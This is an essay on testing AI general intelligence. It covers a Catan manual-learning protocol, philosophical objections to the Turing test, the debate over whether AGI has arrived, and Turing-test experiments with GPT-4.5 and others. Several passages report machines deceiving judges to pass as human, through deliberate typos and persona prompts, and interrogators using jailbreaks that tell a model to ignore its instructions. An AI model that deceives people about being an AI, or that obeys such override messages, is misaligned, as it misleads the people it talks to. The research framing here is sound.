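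The publisher also produces variants of its own. In January 2026 CATAN (2026) issued rules for a card version with event cards, in which a player needs seven points to win. A March rulebook from CATAN (2026) describes a version in which players draw their settlements and roads with pens. These rules can't be in the training data of models trained before their release, but much of the original game carries over, and later models may well have been trained on the new rules.

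*LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* proposes an experiment in which humans and models enter the same tournaments. It pairs well-known games with invented counterparts: chess with "Fantastical chess", Go with "Shove", and Connect 4 with "Hugs and Kisses". If a model does much worse than the humans at the invented game but not at its familiar partner, it was probably relying on what it already knew. People who know Catan will also slip into old habits when they play an altered version, so the human players should have some experience of the original. Otherwise, the model will face a difficulty that they don't.

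The "Gardner test" would reveal a game's rules only when play begins, so that developers could not prepare for that particular game. Scientific American named the test after its former contributor Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, but it needed each game's rules before it started training. Competitions in general game playing, a field of research on programs that can play an arbitrary game from its rules, already reveal the rules at the start. However, they use a formal mathematical language, while the Gardner test would use ordinary English.

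Scientific American suggests starting with games such as Connect Four, Hex and Pentago, and with games that Gardner wrote about. All of these are in print, so an LLM may have learned them well in training even if nobody told its developers which game the test would use. A better test would use an altered or unpublished game and reveal it at the start.

### Carlini's forecasting question

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on machine learning, wanted people to make predictions about AI that could turn out to be wrong. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that nobody can refute "AIs can never reason", whereas a prediction that no AI will ever beat a human at Go is easy to refute. He wrote roughly 30 questions for this purpose, including the board-game question that forecasters bet on at Manifold, which uses the casual player as its standard.

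The version on Manifold uses family games of the kind that an ordinary shop sells. Nobody may fine-tune the system (train it further) on examples of the particular game. Before each turn the system receives video from a player's viewpoint and audio of the conversation at the table, and a person can move the pieces for it. A system that makes obviously illegal or nonsensical moves doesn't count as playing like a casual player.

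This is a sensible test of whether AI can join a family game, but it doesn't isolate learning from the manual. Games sold in ordinary shops have published rules, and Carlini's definition of an AI system includes models with internet access, so a system could look up strategy. Carlini says the question is meant to test whether models can generalise to new problems from a description alone, but admits that it doesn't measure this completely.

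The market gave a 51% chance of success by 2027 and 77% by 2030. These numbers deserve little weight because only seven people had traded, and the prices on Manifold were identical when only six had. Carlini's own respondents were also overconfident. He asked for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer, but *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) found that on a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the answer.

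### A workable protocol

An examiner could start with an altered version of Catan and reveal its rules on the day of the test. In the manual-only condition, the system receives the complete manual, including the pictures, and has no internet access, so that it knows the game only from its written rules. It may consult the manual during play, as people do. The examiner also runs a separate set of games without the manual to measure how well the system can already play.

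Practice needs a limit, which could be three games of Catan. These take between three and four and a half hours in total, close to Carlini's "several hours". The examiner could score the first game separately, because it is the purest test of learning from the manual, and then let the system and its human opponents play two more before the main series. The system may keep notes from one game to the next, but its developers may not retrain it.

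The harness, the software that gives a model the game state, memory and tools and carries out its moves, can easily do part of the test for it. If the harness lists the legal moves, the system no longer has to find them. If it shows the expected yield of every corner, it has done the arithmetic in the first worked example. The harness should describe the board, pass on offers and messages, and carry out the system's decisions. A short deadline for building it would also help. In a Manifold question about unfamiliar computer games, programmers have only days to connect an AI to a game, and one commenter thought this ruled out traditional fine-tuning and engineering for the particular game.

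Existing rules differ in how they treat illegal moves. In the Gardner test, any departure from the rules means failure. In *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, a player forfeits after more than 20 illegal attempts in a row. Human tournaments are more lenient than the Gardner test. Under Catan Studio's *Catan Championship Tournament Rules* (2019), a breach counts as normal play unless someone reports it immediately. Requiring a perfect record would therefore hold the system to a stricter standard than people meet. The fairest solution is probably for the harness to reject illegal moves, count them, and allow the system about as many as the human newcomers make.

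The opponents should be three casual players who learned the altered game from the same manual and had the same practice. They shouldn't know which player is the machine, because if they did, they might refuse to trade with it or keep using the robber against it. Typed messages would hide its identity, at least for a while.

An examiner could base the schedule on tournament rules. Catan Studio's *CATAN National Championship* (2021) has organisers plan the starting positions in advance and play every game until someone has ten points, with timed turns if necessary. An examiner could likewise give the system each of the four seats equally often. But a test needs far more games than a championship. Under CATAN's *World Championship Tournament Rules* (2025), everyone plays four games in the preliminary round. A player exactly as good as the other three at the table would lose all four about 32%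 of the time.

Four equally good players will each win a quarter of their games in the long run, so parity is a win rate of 25%, not 50%. After 100 games, the 95% margin of error around that rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{100}}\approx0.085,$$

or 8.5 percentage points. A system that won 25 games might really have a win rate of 17% or 33%.

As in the Imitation Game, the examiner has to decide how far below parity a system may be and still pass. If the whole interval must be above 20%, a system that plays 100 games has to win at least 29, and one exactly as good as its opponents would do that only about one time in five. Giving such a system an 80% chance of passing would take about 590 games. With three human opponents in each game, that is roughly 1,800 to 2,700 hours of people's time. Recording every player's final score would add useful detail without requiring more games, since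 a system that usually finishes with nine points is much closer to parity than one that usually finishes with three.

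## Arguments about what passing a conversation test proves

Philosophers have argued far more about conversation tests than about board-game tests. Some critics think an unintelligent machine could pass the Imitation Game, and others think an intelligent one could fail it. Most of these critics have the Standard Turing Test in mind, but nearly all their arguments also apply to the original game.

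### A machine that stores every conversation

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle store a response to every possible input. The machine takes account of everything said so far, but it "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response". They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense. Copeland quotes the passage in his introduction to Turing's paper.

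In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep those replies consistent, they answer as a definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of anything clever it types, such as a pun.

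Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He concludes that it also matters how a system produces its replies. He rules out one kind of inner process but doesn't require any particular kind, so minds unlike ours can still be intelligent. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he would call them intelligent even if psychologists found that their minds worked very differently from ours.

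Block answers the objection that any machine's intelligence is really that of its builders by arguing that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as a child does despite the parents' efforts. He compares the stored-answer machine to Jones, a man who seems brilliant at chess until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other.

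The obvious reply is that the table would be too big. Take a conversation of 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words, typed with 26 letters and a space. The number of possible strings is

$$27^{3000}\approx10^{4294}.$$

Nearly all strings of 3,000 letters are gibberish. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, which would leave around $2^{3000}$, or $10^{903}$, plausible strings, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Block considers a figure of $10^{1500}$ for an hour's conversation, based on 100 sentences with $10^{15}$ meaningful possibilities for each. He also describes a machine with a smaller table, which branches like a tree and holds only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half the sentences, this reduces the number of conversations to about $10^{750}$, still far too many to store.

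Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible. If "intelligent" means "able to converse sensibly", one imaginable exception refutes the definition. Block has called Turing's proposal an especially influential behaviourist definition. Copeland accepts Block's reasoning but denies that it affects Turing, because he finds no evidence in the text that Turing was defining anything. On Copeland's reading, Turing claimed only that whatever plays the game well does in fact think, and no stored-answer machine will ever play it. Turing also saw why time mattered. In the 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman remarked that a machine could find the best chess moves by analysing every variation, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in this "time factor".

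Because of the table's size, passing the test can still be evidence of intelligence in a real machine, but this doesn't justify defining intelligence as passing the test. Nor does the table's size rule out machines that pass with much less than a full table. Block suggests combining a few stored conversations with the tricks of a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The program looked for key words and ranked them. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it gave "father" priority and asked what else came to mind about the person's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine doesn't need perfect replies to match them.

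A defender might add that an intelligent system must avoid the exponential growth that makes the table so large. Block points out that this is a condition on the system's inner workings, so the defender has conceded Block's main point. He also describes a computer that avoids the growth by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and so types what you would type. He doesn't think it would be intelligent either. This example is much less convincing than the table, because the simulation would have to reproduce every step of your reasoning in some form, and Block offers little more than his opinion that it wouldn't be intelligent.

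LLMs can't be stored-answer machines, because their connections have room for only a tiny fraction of those conversations. They have to work out most of their replies, though they may well have memorised answers to popular questions. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), the philosopher Tim Maudlin instead argues that LLMs prove an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which the other side disputes.

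### The Chinese Room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, published a broader objection in 1980. He imagines being locked in a room with a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters, and he writes replies in Chinese by following the rules, which refer only to the characters' shapes. The rules are so good that his replies look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer that ran the same rules as a program would have nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

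Objecting to the size of Block's table doesn't answer Searle, because his book may contain any program, including one that reasons and learns. The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, and perhaps Searle, the book and the notes together understand it even though Searle alone does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But if someone then asked him in English whether the story he had just discussed in Chinese was funny, he would have no idea, even though his Chinese answers might explain the joke. Arguably, he would be carrying out the thinking of someone whose thoughts he didn't share. This doesn't prove that the system understands Chinese, but it means Searle's own ignorance can't show that it doesn't.

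The amount of computation should also make us cautious about our intuitions. An LLM with 100 billion connections needs roughly 200 billion arithmetical operations to produce one fragment of text. At one operation a second, Searle would take more than 6,000 years to produce each fragment. He could fairly say that speed makes no difference to the principle, but a man looking things up in a book is a poor picture of such a process, and his conclusion seems obvious largely because of that picture.

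Searle's Chinese Room is a serious objection to Turing's claim about thinking, but a much weaker one to a test of what a system can do, because its conclusion is about understanding. A room that could discuss any subject in Chinese would have a good part of the ability that AGI requires, even if Searle is right that nothing in it understands the conversation.

### Intelligent machines that would fail

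Turing himself raised the main objection on the other side, that a machine might think and still fail the test. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Likewise, machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it needn't trouble us if a machine can play the game well anyway, so he conceded that failing the test proves little.

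In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French made the same point with a story. The people of a northern island have never seen anything fly except seagulls. Their philosophers agree that something can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Seagulls pass, but helicopters and bats fail, so the test detects only flight like a seagull's. French thought Turing's test likewise detects only human intelligence.

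Anyone who treats a pass as sufficient can accept all this, because the islanders never judge that a rock can fly. The story is a stronger objection to the AGI proposal, which requires a pass. A machine that could learn almost any office job in a week but always wrote in a recognisably odd style would fail the Imitation Game, so under the proposal it would not count as an AGI.

French also argued that no machine could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do. His interrogator first surveys many people, asking questions such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or whether "Flugly" would better suit a glamorous film star or a child's teddy bear. Nobody has learned the answers, but people tend to agree on them because they share countless associations picked up over a lifetime. French called such questions subcognitive because they draw on processes below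 the level of awareness. A machine that had not lived a human life would give a different pattern of answers, which the interrogator could compare with the survey.

The best reply is that these associations leave traces in what people write. A system trained on enough text could learn which sounds seem cuddly and which seem glamorous without ever holding a teddy bear. French revised his assessment in 2012 in light of the huge data collections then available, and LLMs have since learned from far more text. Subcognitive questions may still expose some machines, but French's argument no longer gives much reason to think they will expose all of them. This reply doesn't affect the seagull story, which doesn't depend on whether machines can pass the test.

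### What an interrogator's verdict measures

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) summarises several objections to the game that the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford published in 1995. One is that it rewards deception. In the Loebner competition, a contest for conversation programs, a winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at the speed of a human typist. This helped it to seem human but made it no more capable. Turing expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic for the same reason. A team that wants its machine to pass has to spend some time hiding whatever the machine does better than people.

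Sterrett's defence of the original game provides the best reply, because she values pretence that requires a player to work out what the interrogator will believe. That is a real ability, and an honest exchange might never test it. But a player can mistype a word now and then without considering what anyone believes. An examiner could remove some of these simple tricks by sending every answer after the same delay and having an intermediary retype it, which Turing's rules allow, though players could still make deliberate errors of fact.

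Hayes and Ford also complained that it is unclear what the game tests. When a machine passes, it may be intelligent, or the interrogator may not have been clever enough to ask revealing questions. Block thinks judges can err in both directions, by rejecting intelligent machines with a "machinish" style and by accepting mindless ones. Some Loebner judges also mistook a human for a machine because the person wrote long, polished and informative paragraphs.

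On Proudfoot's response-dependence reading, intelligence depends on the judge's response, much as colour does on a simple theory in which a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. But colour vision hardly changes from one generation to the next, whereas people's experience of machines changes quickly. Someone who has used chatbots for years will notice habits that nobody would have noticed in the 1960s. A machine could then stop being intelligent merely because its interrogators had become more experienced, which is hard to believe. For measurement, it is more sensible to treat the interrogator as an instrument that needs checking. Experimenters can check it by varying the interrogators and comparing the machine with human witnesses.

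The game also gives a pass or a fail rather than a graded measure of ability. The misidentification rate is a number, but a machine could become more capable and score worse because it had become easier to recognise. The rate also doesn't show which abilities a failed machine lacked. Sugawara and Tsugita recommend that people who design tests of language understanding specify the skills, tasks and kinds of text covered, so that others can agree on what a score means. A defender of the game could get a graded result by recording how many minutes of questioning interrogators need before they do clearly better than chance. This would distinguish a machine that fooled people for five minutes from one that fooled them for five hours, though it would still only measure how well a machine imitates a person.

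Learning over time is especially hard to test through conversation. Block notes that his machine could pose as a sort of Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, so ignorance of recent events wouldn't expose it. To find out whether a witness can learn, an interrogator has to teach it something new and check later what it has retained. A five-minute session leaves hardly any time for that, though a longer game could allow it.

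### Passing as evidence

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal the brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Turing added that instead of arguing about it, people follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. He thought Jefferson would probably accept that a machine thinks if it could hold a conversation like the one about a summer's day.

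Maudlin objects in the Daily Nous discussion that we know more about other people than how they behave. We also know that they have brains like ours and grew up as we did, and it is rational to take this into account. He can tell at a glance whether something in a grocery shop is a real fruit, but if he learned that people had been making convincing imitations, he would need to look harder. This is a good reply to the charge that asking more of a machine than of a person is mere prejudice, especially when the machine's makers trained it on human conversation. But after looking harder, he might still conclude that the fruit is real.

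The philosopher James Moor gave the most useful defence of the test. He read it as a source of inductive evidence, so passing a rigorous test would justify concluding that a machine was intelligent but wouldn't guarantee it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* explains that later evidence can overturn such a conclusion, so one impressive game wouldn't oblige anyone to ignore a series of poor ones. Moor's reading also deals with Block's machine, because someone who opened it and found tapes of stored conversations would withdraw the conclusion.

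The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often intelligent machines pass than unintelligent ones. Suppose that, before a test, we give a machine a 10% chance of being intelligent. Suppose also that 60% of intelligent machines would pass, because the rest aren't human-like enough, and that 20% of unintelligent ones would pass by trickery. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a machine which passes is intelligent is

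$$\frac{0.10\times0.60}{0.10\times0.60+0.90\times0.20}=0.25.$$

A pass raises the chance that the machine is intelligent from 10% to 25%, and a failure lowers it to about 5%. If better questions let only 1% of unintelligent machines through, and intelligent ones still passed 60% of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 87%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Moor asked for a rigorous test. Block's hybrid of stored answers and tricks matters if it means that more than 20% of unintelligent machines would pass, and French's seagull example matters if it means that fewer than 60% of intelligent ones would.

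### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in Nature that current LLMs already have general intelligence. An article by Erika Johnson for their university, UC San Diego, describes three tiers of evidence they consider. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. The four conclude that the leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

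Chen and his colleagues argue from accumulated evidence, much as Moor did, rather than from a single decisive test. They also try to remove requirements that people themselves don't meet. They point out that no individual knows everything or masters every field, and that people have false memories, just as LLMs invent facts. LLMs have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Chen and his colleagues accept that LLMs don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question accurately, even though it spoke only when asked.

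These comparisons drew most of the criticism on Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then calls it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve controlling a body. A disembodied alien might be intelligent, he wrote, but by that definition it wouldn't have general intelligence. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and he thought the Oracle was too brief an answer. Conner and Story are right that the comment's argument is too hasty here. A safer claim would have been that LLMs have a general ability to solve problems that people give them in text, which is a large part of what people mean by AGI but not all of it.

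A more serious difficulty is that children learn from far fewer examples than LLMs do. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but someone who needed ten years for every new game would be a very poor learner. Elisa Freschi argues on Daily Nous that the gap between an infant and an LLM is so great that the infant must be doing something different, which is recognising patterns. David Duffy doubts that a difference in the amount of data shows this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports Chollet's related objection that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data. The chess comparison doesn't meet this objection, because Chollet is concerned with how efficiently a system learns its next skill.

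Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), accuse Chen and his colleagues of weakening the term "AGI". They argue that it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that developers can train systems on the benchmarks that are supposed to show this competence. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they hadn't seen before, but this doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly.

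They also describe a comparison in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. This is relevant to the view of intelligence in Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, which also criticises the comment and describes intelligence as an inner state that allows someone to produce doubt and resolve it. The experiment is good evidence that matching answers can hide a difference in judgement. It is weaker evidence against behavioural tests in general, because the researchers found the difference in the models' behaviour by looking at confidence as well as ratings. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also list abilities that models lacked in early 2026, such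 as reasoning over long tasks, but lists of this kind date more quickly than their point about similar behaviour.

Alfredo Vannacci extends the argument about inner processes in a letter to Nature (*AI and the human mind*, 2026). Chen and his colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and compare their outputs. Vannacci replies that only the human mind is a black box, because we know that LLMs work by predicting text, and that this explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. He argues that establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

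This standard seems too demanding. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the activity of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Knowing that engineers trained a network to predict text also doesn't tell us what it does to predict well. Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2026), who is less optimistic about human-level AI than Chen and his colleagues, recommends studying the mechanisms directly. Researchers can alter parts of a network to see whether it uses a particular algorithm, or look for an internal model of the world behind its answers. The commenter cites evidence both for and against such world models. These studies can supplement Moor's inductive reading by raising or lowering our confidence after a machine passes the test.

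*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, rejects the assumption that human-level intelligence is a single thing. It describes such intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have reached it in one sense and not in another. This seems the most sensible response to the comment. The evidence from conversation and expert examinations is impressive, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss it because a calculator is also good at arithmetic. But it mostly concerns what LLMs can do after training on an enormous amount of relevant text, rather than how well they learn something new.

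### Which objections also apply to the board game

Objections about inner processes apply to every behavioural test, including the manual test. Block extends his machine from conversation to all behaviour. If a creature's eyes send its brain pictures of black and white dots, it could see only finitely many series of pictures in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a response to each. They could also store responses for every possible manual and every course a game might take. Searle could follow a rule book that turned Chinese descriptions of the board into good moves, without knowing that he was playing a game. Vannacci could say that text prediction fully explains an LLM's victory at Catan. Conner's objection also applies, because the manual tells the player the goal.

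Chollet's objection and the complaint that developers train for benchmarks apply to both tests, but are easier to answer for the board game. Nobody can build Block's full table, and changing Catan's rules makes much of a model's stored advice about the game useless. An interrogator can invent unexpected questions, but cannot similarly make a model's whole knowledge of human conversation misleading.

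The other objections apply mainly to tests of imitation. French's objection that the Turing test detects only human-like intelligence has little force in Catan, where a strange but legal strategy wins as many points as a familiar one. The system doesn't need human associations with invented words such as "Flugblogs". It gains nothing by mistyping, and if it pretends to be bad at arithmetic, it will choose worse places for its settlements. Players may bluff about their cards, but they earn no points for seeming human. The rules determine the winner, so a gullible judge can't change the result. Points and win rates provide a scale, and the examiner can compare the first game with the fourth to see whether the system has learned.

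## Imitation Game experiments with human judges

The Loebner Prize, a yearly competition that Hugh Loebner founded in 1990, was the best-known public trial of Turing's idea for almost thirty years. It ended in 2019, and nobody ever won the prize for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person. Michal Lewandowski and colleagues give this history in *The Turing Game*, a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025).

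The judges also mistook people for machines. At the first contest, in 1991, Cynthia Clay was one of the hidden humans and answered questions about Shakespeare. According to Shieber, three judges took her for a computer, and one of them thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare. The organisers called the hidden humans confederates, and researchers later named this kind of mistake the confederate effect. A machine's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the humans' scores.

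Publicity about the test has often left out such comparisons. In 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed, because a third of the judges believed it was human after five minutes. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could excuse its poor English and gaps in its knowledge. A third is more than the 30% in Turing's forecast, but Turing did not propose that figure as a pass mark.

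### A mass online game

In 2023 the company AI21 Labs put a game online in which people chatted for two minutes with a stranger and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports the results from more than 1.5 million players, who guessed correctly in 68% of games. They judged their partner to be human in 73% of games with a person and 40% of games with a bot, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. In the other 27% of games with a person, they mistook the person for a bot, which is known as the confederate effect.

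According to AI21 Labs' *Play “Human or Not?” yourself*, many players judged by typos and slang, which they assumed bots don't use, although most of the models in the game had been trained to use both.

With so many games, the percentages have almost no sampling error, but they are still hard to interpret. Players set their own goals, and some tried to pass as bots, which explains part of the 27% error rate for human partners. Each player had only 20 seconds to write a message, which left little time for a searching question. The bots also ran on several models and played many different characters, so the overall rate doesn't show how well the best of them did. Jannai and colleagues point out that a 60% success rate against bots fits Turing's forecast of no more than 70%, but that the comparison isn't completely fair, because their chats were shorter and the design of the game may have affected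 the result.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), then ran tests with fixed roles. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators questioned one witness at a time on a public website. OpenAI's GPT-4, with the best of several prompts, passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) repeated the comparison as a randomised experiment with five-minute conversations. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real people 67%. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, was judged human 22% of the time in both studies.

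Jones and Bergen called the 54% a pass because interrogators were no better than chance at recognising GPT-4. This is too generous, because the interrogators judged people to be human 13 percentage points more often than they did GPT-4. Their verdicts therefore carried some information about who was a machine. They were at chance with GPT-4 partly because they tended to answer "human" for everyone. An interrogator who questions a person and a machine together can't answer "human" for both, since one of them has to be the machine.

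### Three players and five minutes

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the largest controlled experiment of this kind. An interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then chose which one was human. Each message could have up to 300 characters. The interrogator could stop early but had to decide after five minutes. The software delayed the machine's messages in proportion to their length, so that its speed wouldn't expose it.

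Jones and Bergen ran the experiment twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates (average age 21) and then with 158 people (average age 39) from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. As interrogators, they met four different machines, which the software picked at random from four groups. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained for analysis. The games were short even given the time limit, with a median of eight messages per conversation, or about four from the interrogator to each witness.

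The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check on the interrogators. If the interrogators couldn't tell even ELIZA from a human, their judging the other machines human 50% of the time would show only that they weren't trying.

All the language models received a prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also contained the instructions the human players saw, recent news, and facts the human players would all know, such as the psychology courses on offer. In some games GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier round of games.

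The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts, assuming the games are independent. Each interrogator played four games, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (60–77%) | 76% (68–82%) | 73% |
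| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% (36–55%) | 65% (57–72%) | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% (16–40%) | 47% (36–59%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (18–40%) | 42% (32–53%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (11–30%) | 27% (18–39%) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (9–29%) | 25% (17–37%) | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule's weakness is that a small experiment makes it easier to pass. Llama 3.1 with the persona passes among undergraduates even though its interval goes down to 36%, so they may have been able to spot it nearly two times out of three. An alternative rule would require the whole interval to be above 45%, allowing a shortfall of five points. Under this rule, GPT-4.5 with the persona still passes easily in both groups, but Llama 3.1 with the persona passes only among Prolific workers. Without the persona,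 neither model passes in either group.

GPT-4.5's rate is so far above 50% that one might question whether it is a pass. Sterrett thought such a result would show only that interrogators had a mistaken idea of how people talk. Jones and Bergen largely agree, since they think the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations of a human or defies those of an AI. But they add that people differ in this too. If two people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the time because of a livelier manner, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

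### How much of the pass belongs to the prompt

With the persona, GPT-4.5's rate doubled from 36% to 73%. The neural network was the same in both cases, so the increase can't come from a difference in underlying abilities. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did no better than ELIZA, within the experiment's margin of error.

Jones and Bergen deny that this undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that an LLM without any would fail trivially by identifying itself as an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. Both replies are reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass. Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that making these models indistinguishable from people is "relatively easy", but his paper with Bergen leaves open how far the results depend on this prompt.

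The replies are less convincing if passing is supposed to be a sign of general intelligence. The prompt without the persona included the fact that this was a Turing test and the goal, but the models still failed to work out what sort of person an interrogator would believe in. Sterrett valued the game for testing this ability. Jones and Bergen found a convincing persona by trial and error, so the 73% is a joint result of the model and its prompt writers.

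A few tricks of style were not enough for the machine to be chosen as the human more than half the time. Jones and Bergen point out that it competed against a real person in every game, and that person could also make typos and use slang. The machine therefore had to seem more human than most of the people it faced.

### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about sonnets, sums and chess, but in 61% of the games the interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The figures overlap because an interrogator could do several of these things in one game.

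Their reasons were similar. The most common, at 27%, concerned the witness's writing style, such as a typo, and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Many interrogators cited just a feeling. Some judged ELIZA, which could only match key words, to be human because it didn't behave like the AI systems they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

Interrogators rarely asked the most effective questions. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who thought of these questions may have been better interrogators anyway. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective methods. LLMs are trained on many descriptions of being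 in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce another.

Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were also right more often than most. To pass as human, an LLM has to hide a much wider range of knowledge than Turing's machine, which only needed to make mistakes in arithmetic.

The undergraduates were better than the Prolific workers at identifying every machine, by 6 to 21 percentage points. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they did better with almost every kind of question. It may have helped that they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about local slang or places to have lunch. The persona may also have been less convincing to people of about the same age. Even so, the undergraduates judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, rather than their fellow student, in more than two-thirds of games.

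### Does more time help?

Four messages to each witness allowed little questioning, so Jones and Bergen ran another study with fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who completed 396 games and exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation.

GPT-5 with the same persona prompt fooled the interrogators in 59% of games (interval 51% to 67%). Llama 3.1 fooled them in 56% (interval 48% to 63%) and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models therefore also pass under the stricter rule that the whole interval must be above 45%.

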